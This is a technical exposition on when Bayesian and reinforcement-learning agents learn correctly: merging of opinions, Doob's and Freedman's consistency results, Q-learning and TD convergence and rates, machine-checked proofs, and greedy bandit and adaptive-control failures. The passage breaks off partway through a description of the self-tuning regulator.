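An agent whose predictions of the next symbol become correct can still have incorrect beliefs about the distant future. Suppose a coin always lands heads, and the agent uses Laplace's rule, which gives heads probability $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ heads in $n$ tosses. After 1,000 heads, the agent gives the next toss a 99.9% chance of heads. But it gives only a 0.1% chance to a million more heads in a row, and it always gives zero probability to heads forever.

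Blackwell and Dubins (1962) found a condition under which beliefs about the whole future become correct. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states their theorem in terms of total variation distance and absolute continuity. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The true distribution $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to the agent's distribution $Q$ if every event with probability zero under $Q$ also has probability zero under $P$. If this condition holds, the two opinions merge, meaning that the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future, given the data so far, tends to zero almost surely under $P$.

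Laplace's rule violates the condition when the coin always lands heads, because the rule gives "heads forever" probability zero. An agent can fix this by giving the hypothesis "always heads" a prior weight of $1/1024$ and Laplace's rule the rest. The agent then assigns "heads forever" a probability of 49.5% after 1,000 heads and 99% after 100,000 heads. Any Bayesian mixture that includes the truth satisfies the condition, since an event with probability zero under the mixture must have probability zero under each of its hypotheses.

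*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is also essentially necessary. This condition is demanding. Leike cites Ryabko's result that no single predictor merges in this sense with every possible coin bias. Laplace's rule achieves a weaker form of merging for every bias, in which forecasts over any fixed number of future tosses become correct.

The "almost surely" in the theorem means with probability 1 under $P$, which matters if $P$ is someone's opinion. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) gives the Bayesian reading, in which a forecaster who holds opinion $P$ is certain that the two forecasts will converge. Her certainty is evidence about the world only if her opinion is sound.

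### Doob's theorem

The mixture bound gives no information when the hypotheses form a continuum. A smooth prior over all coin biases between 0 and 1 gives each single bias weight zero, so $\ln(1/w)$ is infinite. Doob (1949) proved a theorem that covers this case. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) presents a version in which the observations are independent draws from one distribution and different parameters give different distributions. The posterior is then consistent on a set of parameters with prior probability 1. If the true parameter lies in this set, the posterior probability of any neighbourhood of that parameter tends to 1 almost surely.

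The proof treats the parameter as drawn at random from the prior. The agent's posterior mean of an integrable function of the parameter is then a martingale, because its expected next value, given the observations so far, is its current value. This martingale converges to the function's mean given the entire infinite sequence of observations. That sequence determines the parameter, because its long-run frequencies give the distribution and the distribution identifies the parameter. The posterior mean therefore converges to the function's true value, except in cases that have probability zero under the prior.

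Doob's theorem guarantees consistency only on a set of parameter values with prior probability 1, and the true value may lie outside that set. If an agent puts its entire prior on a bias of 0.5, it will believe in 0.5 forever, even if the true bias is 0.6. Miller replies that this only shows the effect of a poor prior. With finitely many parameters and a prior density that is positive everywhere, the exceptions have zero volume. But he concedes that one cannot tell whether consistency holds for any given parameter value. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) still describes this as the theorem's major drawback, and seeks consistency through a stricter condition on how distinguishable the parameter values are.

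Despite this drawback, Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, calls Doob's result completely satisfactory if nature draws the parameter at random from a known distribution. But an evaluator who faces one fixed, unknown environment needs to know whether that environment is among the exceptions.

### Priors that lead to the wrong answer

Freedman shows that if each observation has only finitely many possible values, as with a coin or a die, the posterior is consistent exactly at the parameters in the support of the prior. A parameter is in the support if every neighbourhood of it has positive prior probability.

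This fails when the observations can take infinitely many values. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, recall an example from Freedman's work in which the observations are positive integers from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution, yet the posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4, whose mean is a third as large. For any wrong distribution, Freedman can construct such a prior whose posterior converges to it.

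The problem comes from the tail, the probabilities of very large integers. A neighbourhood in Freedman's sense restricts the probabilities of only finitely many integers, so a prior can put plenty of weight on hypotheses that match the truth for small integers but give large integers far too little probability. As larger integers keep appearing, these hypotheses lose weight to others that fit worse overall. Freedman attributes this to a "serious prejudice about the shape of the tails".

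Diaconis and Freedman report the objection that no one would use such a prior, and admit that Freedman had built his priors "with malice aforethought". *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) therefore studies less contrived priors. A tail-free prior is consistent for every distribution on the integers, but the paper shows that giving extra weight to one particular distribution can make the prior inconsistent. Jeffreys had suggested similar priors for testing hypotheses.

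In the 1986 example, an agent estimates a location $\theta$ from observations $\theta + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ have an unknown symmetric distribution. Its prior for $\theta$ is normal, and its prior for the error distribution is a symmetrized Dirichlet prior, a standard choice, centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. For some error densities with three peaks, the highest at zero, the estimate does not converge. When $n$ is large, it is close to $\theta + \gamma$ with probability about one half and close to $\theta - \gamma$ otherwise, for some fixed $\gamma \neq 0$. The sample mean or median would converge to $\theta$.

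In these cases the agent's estimate behaves as if the errors were Cauchy, tending toward the value $m$ that minimizes the average of $\ln(1 + (x_i - m)^2)$. Suppose $\theta = 0$, 10% of the errors fall in a tall narrow peak near 0, and 45% fall near each of $-10$ and 10. The average is about 4.2 at $m = 0$ but only 3.2 at $m = \pm 10$. Diaconis and Freedman argue that the estimate is consistent if the error density has a single peak and is strongly unimodal.

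Freedman proved in 1965 that such failures are typical in a topological sense, since the consistent pairs of prior and parameter form a topologically negligible set. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) concludes from this only that a condition on the prior is missing. Schwartz (1965) supplied one, which requires the prior to give positive probability to the set of distributions within any given relative entropy of the truth. Unlike Freedman's neighbourhoods, relative entropy takes the tails of the distributions into account.

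The mixture argument shows why this helps. If the prior gives total weight $w$ to hypotheses with a relative entropy of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the total expected error over $n$ independent observations is at most $\ln(1/w) + n\varepsilon$. For a coin with bias 0.6 and a uniform prior, biases within about 0.007 of the truth have a relative entropy below 0.0001 and a total weight of about 0.014, so the total expected error over 10,000 tosses is at most about 5.3 nats. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the average error per step tends to zero. Together with a further condition on the model, Schwartz's condition is sufficient for consistency. It is not necessary, because in some models the posterior is consistent even though no prior satisfies the condition.

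### When the truth is not on the list

If realizability fails, the posterior still concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. Berk (1966) is the standard reference for this general result. For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and the agent considers only the biases 0.45 and 0.9. The relative entropy from the truth is 0.045 nats per toss for 0.45 and 0.311 for 0.9. The log odds therefore shift toward 0.45 by 0.266 per toss on average, and after 100 tosses the odds are typically several hundred billion to one in its favour.

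The hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy may be the worst one for the task. An agent that believes the probability of heads is 0.45 always bets on tails and loses 60% of its bets. If it believed the probability was 0.9, it would always bet on heads and lose only 40%, the same as an agent that knew the true bias. Relative entropy penalizes the 0.9 hypothesis for overconfidence, but overconfidence does no harm to these bets.

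Sometimes two or more hypotheses tie for closest to the truth. If the coin is fair and the agent considers the biases 0.25 and 0.75, both are equally far from the truth. The odds of 0.75 against 0.25 triple with every head and fall to a third with every tail. They never settle, so the agent is at times almost certain of 0.25 and at other times of 0.75. If it starts with equal weights on the two, it forecasts exactly 0.5 only when heads and tails are level, which has a probability of only 0.8% after 10,000 tosses. The average error per toss tends to 0.14 nats rather than zero.

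These failures also occur in linear models, which are among the most common models in statistics. Grünwald and van Ommen identify the inconsistency and propose a repair in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014).

Leaving the truth out of a predictor's class can also be harmless. Solomonoff's class does not contain a coin whose bias is an incomputable number, and Leike shows that Solomonoff's predictor does not merge with this coin's distribution in the sense of Blackwell and Dubins. But rational biases come arbitrarily close to the true one, so the fraction of the time that the predictor's forecasts of the next few tosses are wrong goes to zero.

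An evaluator can detect the two coin failures without knowing the truth, by comparing each agent's forecasts with how often heads comes up. The first agent forecasts a 45% chance of heads and sees 60% heads. The second forecasts 75% over long stretches in which it sees about 50% heads.

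## Proving that value estimates and learned policies converge

A Bayesian agent keeps a list of hypotheses and reweights all of them after every observation. Most reinforcement learning agents store less, often just one estimate of future reward for each state and action. After each step, they move one of these estimates slightly towards what they have just observed. Theorists use stochastic approximation, which Robbins and Monro introduced in 1951, to prove that these estimates converge to the correct values.

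### Small, noisy corrections

Suppose we are looking for the point $\theta^*$ at which a function $\bar f$ is zero, but we can observe $\bar f$ only with noise. The Robbins–Monro method starts from a guess and repeats

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + \alpha_{n+1}\big[\bar f(\theta_n) + \Delta_{n+1}\big],$$

where $\alpha_{n+1}$ is the step size and the noise $\Delta_{n+1}$ has mean zero given the past. To estimate the mean $m$ of a random quantity, for instance, take $\bar f(\theta) = m - \theta$. Each new observation then pulls the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards itself, and with $\alpha_n = 1/n$ the estimate is the ordinary average.

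The usual conditions on the step sizes are

$$\sum_n \alpha_n = \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_n \alpha_n^2 < \infty.$$

The first condition prevents the estimate from stopping short of the true value. If there is no noise and $\alpha_n = 1/n^2$ from $n = 2$ onwards, each step multiplies the error by $1 - 1/n^2$. The product of these factors is 1/2, so half of the initial error remains. The second condition prevents noise from moving the estimate indefinitely. A constant step size of 0.1 violates it, and the estimate of the mean then keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation about 23% as large as that of a single observation. If the squares have a finite sum, the total variance of the remaining noise tends to zero.

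Step sizes of the form $n^{-\nu}$ meet both conditions when $1/2 < \nu \le 1$. The second condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, points to a newer method for step sizes with $\nu \le 1/2$.

The classical proof compares the estimates with the solution of a differential equation. Borkar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works. Imagine a clock $\tau$ that advances by $\alpha_n$ at step $n$. On this clock, the recursion looks like a noisy numerical solution of

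$$\frac{d\vartheta}{d\tau} = \bar f(\vartheta).$$

The proof divides the clock's time into blocks of roughly equal length and restarts the equation from the current estimate at the start of each block. The greatest distance between the estimates and the solution within a block tends to zero from one block to the next, because the steps become small and the noise averages out. If every solution of the equation converges to $\theta^*$, the estimates do too, provided they stay bounded.

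Boundedness needs its own proof. Borkar and Meyn (2000), in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from the stability of a second equation, which describes how $\bar f$ behaves very far from the origin. For value estimates, this equation is simpler because it omits rewards, which become negligible next to enormous estimates. Borkar and colleagues warn that people who apply this theorem often overlook two of its assumptions. The first is that the noise has mean zero given the past, which holds only in special cases in reinforcement learning. The second is that the data come from a Markov chain that does not depend on the estimates, which excludes an agent that uses its current estimates to decide how to explore.

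Borkar and colleagues also construct an example with $\bar f(\theta) = -\theta$ in which the estimate converges to zero almost surely while its mean squared error grows to infinity, because increasingly rare runs with increasingly large errors dominate the average. An almost sure convergence theorem therefore does not provide a bound on the expected error.

### The convergence of Q-learning

Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989, applies these corrections to a Markov decision process, an environment in which the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Papers on Q-learning do not divide this sum by the total discount weight, so with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount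 factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, values can be as high as 100. The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r] + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_b Q^*(s',b).$$

The agent does not know the probabilities $p$. It takes $a$ in $s$, sees a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, and updates

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 and a highest estimate of 6 in the next state, the target is $1 + 0.9 \cdot 6 = 6.4$. If the old estimate was 5 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the new estimate is 5.14. The target contains an estimate that may be wrong, unlike the observed values in an ordinary average.

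*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) gave the first full proof that the estimates converge. *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) connected the algorithm with stochastic approximation and proved a more general result. Let $F$ be the operation on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so that $Q^* = FQ^*$. The update then has the Robbins–Monro form, with the correction $\alpha\,[(FQ)(s,a) - Q(s,a) + w]$, where $w$ is the observed target minus its expected value.

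The operation $F$ is a contraction. If every entry of $Q$ is within $D$ of the truth, then the highest entry in each next state is also within $D$ of its true counterpart. Averaging over next states cannot increase this error, and the discount multiplies it by $\gamma$. In symbols,

$$\max_{s,a} |(FQ)(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)| \le \gamma\,\max_{s,a} |Q(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)|.$$

The noise $w$ has mean zero given the past by construction. Its variance may grow with the square of the largest estimate, which Tsitsiklis's general theorem allows. He first proves that the estimates stay bounded, then that the error shrinks in stages. Suppose that from some time on all errors are at most $D$. Apart from the noise, every update moves an entry towards a target within $\gamma D$ of the entry's true value. After enough updates of every entry, the errors are at most $\gamma D$ plus averaged noise that tends to zero.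 With $\gamma = 0.9$, all errors therefore eventually stay below $0.95D$, and the argument repeats with $0.95D$ in place of $D$. After 135 such stages the error is less than a thousandth of the original bound. Each stage ends in finite time, but the proof does not bound its length.

Tsitsiklis needed a new argument because $F$ is guaranteed to shrink only the largest error, while the classical theory used smooth measures such as Euclidean distance. Suppose two states both lead to the first, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and errors of 1 and 0. Applying $F$ makes both errors 0.9, so the largest error falls, but the Euclidean length of the error vector rises from 1 to 1.27.

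The step sizes must satisfy the two conditions separately for every state and action. The first condition requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, because the step sizes for an estimate that it updates only finitely many times have a finite sum. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate can violate this condition, and its estimates for the actions it avoids may then stay wrong. The condition also fails in an environment with states the agent cannot return to.

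Under these conditions, $Q(s,a)$ converges to $Q^*(s,a)$ almost surely for every state and action. Tsitsiklis says that Watkins and Dayan's proof implicitly assumed deterministic step sizes, so it did not cover agents that use experience to decide what to try next. His own proof does, and it extends to some undiscounted problems in which the agent has to reach a final state at minimum cost. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) gives a proof that is self-contained except for one outside result. All of these theorems concern the value estimates, which can converge even if the agent picks its actions at random forever and never behaves well.

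### Convergence that takes $10^{30}$ steps

The smallest possible Markov decision process shows how little the theorem promises. It has one state and one action, the reward is always zero, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The true value is 0. An agent that starts with an estimate of 1 updates

$$q \leftarrow q + \alpha_t(0 + 0.99q - q) = (1 - 0.01\,\alpha_t)\,q.$$

There is no noise, and exploration is not an issue. Everything depends on the step size.

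| Step size $\alpha_t$ | Does it meet both conditions? | Steps until the error halves | Error left after a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t^2$ | no | never | 98% |
| $1/t$ | yes | about $7 \times 10^{29}$ | 87% |
| $t^{-0.6}$ | yes | about 4,300 | 0.2% |
| $100/(100+t)$ | yes | 100 | 0.01% |

The clock $\tau$ explains these numbers. The differential equation is $dq/d\tau = -0.01q$, so the error halves whenever $\tau$ increases by 69.3. With step size $1/t$, $\tau$ is roughly $\ln t$, so the agent has to multiply its total number of steps by $2^{100}$ to halve the error, which therefore shrinks like $t^{-0.01}$. With step size $t^{-0.6}$, $\tau$ is about $2.5\,t^{0.4} - 2$, which reaches 69.3 after some 4,300 steps. In a test of a million steps, the agent with step size $1/t$ would look much more like the one that never converges than like the other two convergent agents.

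Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, show that this pattern is general. With step size $1/t$, the time Q-learning needs can grow exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$, and they prove by an example that this is unavoidable. With $t^{-\omega}$ for $\omega$ between 1/2 and 1, the time grows only polynomially. If we raise $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 in the one-state example, halving the error takes about 1.3 million steps with $t^{-0.6}$, while with $1/t$ each halving multiplies the number of steps by $2^{1000}$. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) gives finite-time error bounds for both kinds of step size, in a version of Q-learning that updates all entries at once.

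In larger environments, uneven sampling can slow learning further. In *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, Szepesvari considers an agent whose step size for each state-action pair is one divided by the number of visits to that pair. For $\gamma$ close to 1, he bounds its error by a multiple of $t^{-R(1-\gamma)}$, where $R$ is the frequency of the rarest pair divided by that of the most common one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives $t^{-0.01}$ again if the agent samples all pairs equally, and $t^{-0.001}$ if it samples the rarest pair a tenth as often as the most common one. This is an upper bound, so a particular agent may do better. Szepesvari also notes that an agent converges faster if it estimates the rewards and transition probabilities and then solves for the values. In the one-state example, such an agent would find the correct value after one step.

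Noise lingers in the same way as the initial error. Suppose the rewards in the one-state example have mean zero and standard deviation 1. After a million steps of size $1/t$, the noise alone gives $q$ a standard deviation of about 1.1, and 60% of the variance comes from the first reward. Multiplying the average of all the rewards by 100 would instead give an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1.

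Devraj and Meyn (2017), in *Fastest Convergence for Q-Learning*, prove a corresponding result for noise from random next states. For an ordinary average, $n$ times the mean squared error is constant. For Q-learning with step size $1/n$, the estimates still converge almost surely, but this product tends to infinity if the optimal policy is unique, the value of the next state is random, and $\gamma \ge 1/2$. This happens because the noise averages out at the normal rate only if errors die out faster than $n^{-1/2}$, and in Q-learning some combination of errors dies out no faster than about $n^{-(1-\gamma)}$.

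A larger step size such as $100/(100+t)$ removes this problem in the one-state example, but choosing the factor 100 requires knowing how slowly the errors shrink. Devraj and Meyn's Zap Q-learning estimates a matrix to use in place of this factor. They prove that the algorithm converges under further assumptions, one of which limits how often the agent's preferred policy changes. Another remedy is to take larger steps, such as $n^{-0.6}$, and report the average of all estimates so far. Borkar and colleagues give conditions under which this average has the smallest possible asymptotic variance.

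In 2026, *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* studied a step-size schedule that decreases linearly to zero at a preset final step $n$. If the step size starts at 1, a run of about 140 steps halves the error in the one-state example. Changing $n$ changes the whole schedule, so a limit result for this schedule compares separate runs of increasing length rather than following a single run.

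### Policy gradient methods

A policy gradient method adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from value estimates, as Q-learning does. In the softmax version, the agent has a parameter $\theta(s,a)$ for each state and action and chooses $a$ in $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\theta(s,a)}$. Each iteration changes the parameters in the direction that increases the policy's value fastest. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients, this method converges to the best achievable value in a finite Markov decision process.

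Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show how slow this can be. They construct environments with at most three actions per state, where the agent starts with equal probabilities for all actions and each run starts in a random state. To bring the average gap to the optimal value down to 0.07, with rewards between $-1$ and 1, the method needs at least

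$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

iterations, where $\eta$ is the step size, $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. Since the gradients are exact, neither more data nor better exploration would help.

Learning is slow partly because an action the agent rarely takes contributes little to the gradient. If one of two actions is better by 0.1 but has a probability of one in a million, an agent with step size 0.1 needs about 50 million iterations to make it as likely as the other. In Li and colleagues' environment, the key states form a chain, and an action's value depends on how well the agent already acts further along. Until the agent acts well there, the best action can look worse than the others and lose probability. The first two key states take at least $|\mathcal{S}|/\eta$ iterations to learn. Each later state takes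 roughly $t^{1.5}$ iterations, where $t$ is the number needed for the state two places before it. If the first state takes a million iterations and we ignore constants, the third takes $10^9$ and the twenty-first about $10^{346}$.

The theorem describes a worst case in which the number of states is at least a constant times $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$, which is $10^{12}$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. Most environments may be far easier. The speed of convergence also depends on the update rule. Natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the gradient, needs on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ iterations to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, regardless of the number of states. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.07$, that is about 140,000 iterations, up to a constant factor. Li and colleagues see this as an argument for PPO and TRPO, two widely used algorithms that build on the natural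 gradient.

### When the table is too large

The Q-learning proof assumes a separate entry for each state and action. With many states the agent has to share parameters between them, a technique called function approximation. In the linear case, it describes each state by a list of features $x(s)$ and estimates the state's value as $x(s)^\top w$ with learned weights $w$. Temporal-difference learning (TD), which estimates the value of a fixed policy, then makes the update

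$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma\,x(s')^\top w - x(s)^\top w\big]\,x(s).$$

A version of a counterexample by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy shows how this can fail. It has two states and a single feature, equal to 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so their estimated values are $w$ and $2w$. The first state leads to the second, which leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so $w = 0$ is exactly right. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an update in the first state changes $w$ by $\alpha(1.98w - w) = 0.98\alpha w$, away from zero. An update in the second changes it by $2\alpha(1.98w - 2w) = -0.04\alpha w$, a much smaller change towards zero. If the agent alternates between them with $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight is about 7,700 times as large after 200 updates.

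Smaller steps don't prevent divergence. With step size $1/t$, the weight grows like $t^{0.47}$. It diverges because the differential equation, now $dw/d\tau = 0.47w$, is unstable, even though the agent visits both states infinitely often, there is no noise, and the step sizes meet both conditions.

The Q-learning proof fails in this example because fitting the weight increases the error by more than the contraction reduces it. If $w = 1$, the estimates are 1 and 2, and the largest error is 2. The Bellman equation gives both states a target of 1.98, which reduces the largest error slightly, as the contraction guarantees. But no single weight produces 1.98 for both states. The least-squares fit is $w = 1.188$, which gives estimates of 1.188 and 2.376, so the largest error rises to 2.376. The error grows like this in every round if $\gamma$ is above 5/6.

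The outcome depends on how often the agent updates each state. If it follows the process, it leaves the first state at once and stays in the second, and $w$ shrinks to zero. The weight diverges if more than about 4% of the updates take place in the first state. In 1997, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that linear TD converges, under mild conditions, if the updates come from following the policy whose value the agent is estimating. Q-learning generally violates this condition, because it learns about the best actions while the agent explores with others. Always choosing the greedy action doesn't guarantee convergence either. In *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, Fairbank and Alonso construct examples that diverge with a greedy policy.

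Later results show that some algorithms avoid divergence. TD diverges on Baird's 1995 counterexample, which became a standard test. Yao (2023), in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*, credits gradient TD methods with removing this divergence. Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, proves that the weights of two other algorithms converge to a bounded region, though they may oscillate inside it forever. One is SARSA(0), which resembles Q-learning but uses the next action the agent actually takes in its target. The other is V(0), the algorithm behind the backgammon program TD-Gammon. For linear Q-learning, Liu, Xie and Zhang proved convergence to a bounded set in 2025 when the exploring policy changes with the estimates.

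Convergence to a bounded set is much weaker than convergence to the right values. If two actions differ in value by 1, we can't tell which one the agent will prefer just from knowing that its weights will end up within 100 of the origin.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Convergence proofs in this field are long, and some published ones are wrong. Zhang gives several examples: an erratum to a 2012 paper on actor-critic algorithms withdraws a major result, a paper on average-reward learning rejects the proof in an earlier peer-reviewed paper, and the second edition of a standard textbook fixes a major gap in the first. He therefore wrote proofs for Q-learning and linear TD in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed logical rules.

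In the checked theorem for Q-learning, the estimates converge to $Q^*$ almost surely when the agent follows a fixed policy in a finite environment. Under this policy, every state-action pair must be reachable from every other, and the process must not be periodic. The step size is $1/(t+2)^\nu$, with $\nu$ strictly between 2/3 and 1. The theorem for linear TD uses the same step sizes and also requires linearly independent features.

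The range for $\nu$ comes from the method of proof. Successive samples from one trajectory depend on each other, so Zhang groups the steps into successive blocks and compares the estimates only at the block boundaries. His bounds on the blocks require $\nu > 2/3$. Neither $1/t$ nor $t^{-0.6}$ is in the range, though a second checked theorem, for independent samples, allows all step sizes that meet the two classical conditions. With $\nu = 0.7$, which is in the range, the agent in the one-state example needs about 29,000 steps to halve its error.

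Zhang did not use the differential equation method, because Lean's mathematical library contains few results on such equations. Instead, he formalized a special case of a theorem by Robbins and Siegmund. Let $z_n \ge 0$ measure the squared distance from the estimates to the truth. If the step sizes $T_n$ meet the two classical conditions and

$$\mathbb{E}[z_{n+1} \mid \text{past}] \le (1 - T_n)\,z_n + C\,T_n^2$$

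for some constant $C$, then $z_n$ tends to zero almost surely. This argument needs a smooth distance, and the largest error is not smooth. Zhang replaces it with the $p$-norm, the $p$-th root of the sum of the errors' $p$-th powers, which approaches the largest error as $p$ grows. With 100 equally frequent state-action pairs and $\gamma = 0.99$, his argument requires $p$ to be above 46,000.

Writing the proof in Lean also required Zhang to prove steps that people usually skip. He spent about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project, on one formula for a conditional expectation that a human reader would accept at once. Chevallier had earlier verified a general convergence theorem and considered the result for Q-learning close. But Zhang points out that when all state-action pairs share one step-size sequence, one still has to prove that the step sizes used on visits to any given pair sum to infinity,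 which he calls "highly nontrivial to formalize".

A checked proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but an evaluator still has to check whether those assumptions hold for the agent she is assessing. The assumption of a fixed policy is the most likely to fail, because agents usually change how they explore as they learn. Zhang expects that extending his framework to such agents, and to SARSA and policy gradient methods, will require major changes. He also leaves convergence rates for later work, so the verified theorem does not rule out an agent needing $10^{30}$ steps to get close to its limit.

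## Checking that correct learning leads to the best actions

The convergence proofs for Q-learning assume that the agent tries every action infinitely often. However, an agent that acts on its estimates selects its own data, and it may stop collecting the data that would correct them. Its estimates then converge and its predictions match what it observes, but it never finds the best actions.

### A greedy agent and the better arm

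Suppose a greedy agent chooses between two arms of a bandit. It knows that the first arm pays 1 with probability 0.5. The second pays 1 with probability 0.6, but the agent doesn't know this and starts with a uniform prior over the probability. It pulls the second arm as long as that arm's estimated mean is at least 0.5, and otherwise pulls the first.

After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the estimated mean is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$, which is at least 0.5 exactly when $s \ge f$. The agent therefore switches to the known arm as soon as failures outnumber successes. It then learns nothing more about the uncertain arm, so the estimate stays below 0.5 and the agent never switches back.

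Let $x$ be the probability that failures ever get ahead by one. Either the first pull fails, or it succeeds and failures must then gain one twice, first to draw level and then to take the lead. Each gain has probability $x$, so

$$x = 0.4 + 0.6\,x^2.$$

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. Since successes outnumber failures in the long run, there is a positive chance that failures never outnumber successes, which rules out 1. The agent permanently abandons the better arm with probability 2/3, and in those runs it does so after five pulls on average.

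A more favourable prior makes this less likely. If the agent starts with nine imaginary successes, observed failures have to outnumber observed successes by ten, which has probability $(2/3)^{10}$, or 1.7%. No fixed number of imaginary successes reduces the probability to zero.

A greedy agent with two uncertain arms also settles on one of them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) proves this by contradiction. If the agent kept switching, it would pull both arms infinitely often, so both averages would converge to the true means and it would stop choosing the worse arm. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) shows that a greedy agent settles even if the arms are equally good. Neither argument guarantees that the agent settles on the better arm, because an arm's average stops changing once the agent stops pulling it.

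Greedy agents ignore the value of information, but agents that take it into account can also fail to learn which action is best. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller who chooses among a finite number of prices without knowing the demand. Even a seller who follows the optimal policy for discounted profit is not certain to learn which price is best.

The bandit with one known arm shows why. Suppose the agent maximizes expected discounted reward with $\gamma = 0.9$, and its first two pulls of the uncertain arm fail. The estimated mean is now 0.25, so another pull yields 0.25 less expected reward than the known arm. Even if that pull revealed the arm's true mean, this would add only 0.14 to expected later reward, since the arm's expected excess over 0.5 is 1/64 and the later steps have a total weight of 9. The optimal agent therefore switches to the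 known arm, and because it learns nothing there, it never switches back. Two initial failures have probability 0.16, so the agent abandons the better arm with at least that probability. This is still the best policy averaged over the agent's prior. Hutter's agent AIXI can stop exploring for the same reason.

### Estimates that are correct only for the actions taken

Borkar and Varaiya (1979) studied this problem in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set* for an agent with a finite list of hypotheses about a Markov chain. The designer has prepared a control law for each hypothesis. At each step, the agent finds the hypothesis that makes its data most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate) and applies the corresponding law.

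*Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier results on such agents. Mandl proved in 1974 that the estimate converges to the truth and the average reward to the optimum if any two hypotheses make different predictions for every action in every state. Bandits violate this condition because two hypotheses may disagree about one arm and agree about the other. Borkar and Varaiya showed that, without the condition, the estimate converges to some hypothesis $\theta^*$ that correctly predicts what happens under its own control law, which control theorists call closed-loop identification. The hypothesis may be wrong about every other action, so its control law is generally not optimal.

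Two hypotheses are enough for an example. Under both, the known arm succeeds with probability 0.5, but the uncertain arm succeeds with probability 0.6 under the first and 0.4 under the second. The first hypothesis is true. The agent starts with it and prefers it in a tie. Each success on the uncertain arm multiplies the odds for the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The agent therefore switches to the second hypothesis if failures ever outnumber successes, which again happens with probability 2/3. It then pulls the known arm for ever, and since both hypotheses fit these results equally well, its estimate for the uncertain arm stays at the wrong value of 0.4. An evaluator who compared the agent's predictions with its observations would find no error.

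Minimum variance control doesn't have this problem, because a suboptimal control law causes prediction errors. The agent chooses its input so that its model predicts an output exactly on target. If the predictable part of the output misses the target, the model's prediction was wrong by the same amount, and the error shows up in the data. In the bandit, the agent expects 0.5 from the known arm and gets 0.5, so it has no evidence that another arm would give 0.6.

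*Controller Identifiability* (2026) gives a general condition for linear quadratic control. If all systems that look the same under the optimal controller also share that controller, the agent doesn't need to tell them apart. The pairs $(0.8, 0.4)$ and $(1.2, 0.6)$ satisfy this condition when the goal is minimum variance, since the optimal controller for both is $u = -2y$. The condition fails when the objective also penalizes inputs. The optimal controller for $(0.8, 0.4)$ is then $u = -0.48y$. A system with parameters of about $(0.895, 0.6)$ looks the same under this controller, but its optimal controller is $u = -0.61y$.

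### The self-tuning regulator

Åström and Wittenmark published the self-tuning regulator in 1973. *Self tuning regulators* describes its simplest version as a loop of two steps. Take the system with correlated noise,

$$y(t+1) = a\,y(t) + b\,u(t) + w(t+1) + c\,w(t), \qquad |c| < 1.$$

1. Fit the one-parameter model $y(t+1) = \alpha\,y(t) + u(t)$ to all data so far by least squares, and call the result $\alpha_t$.
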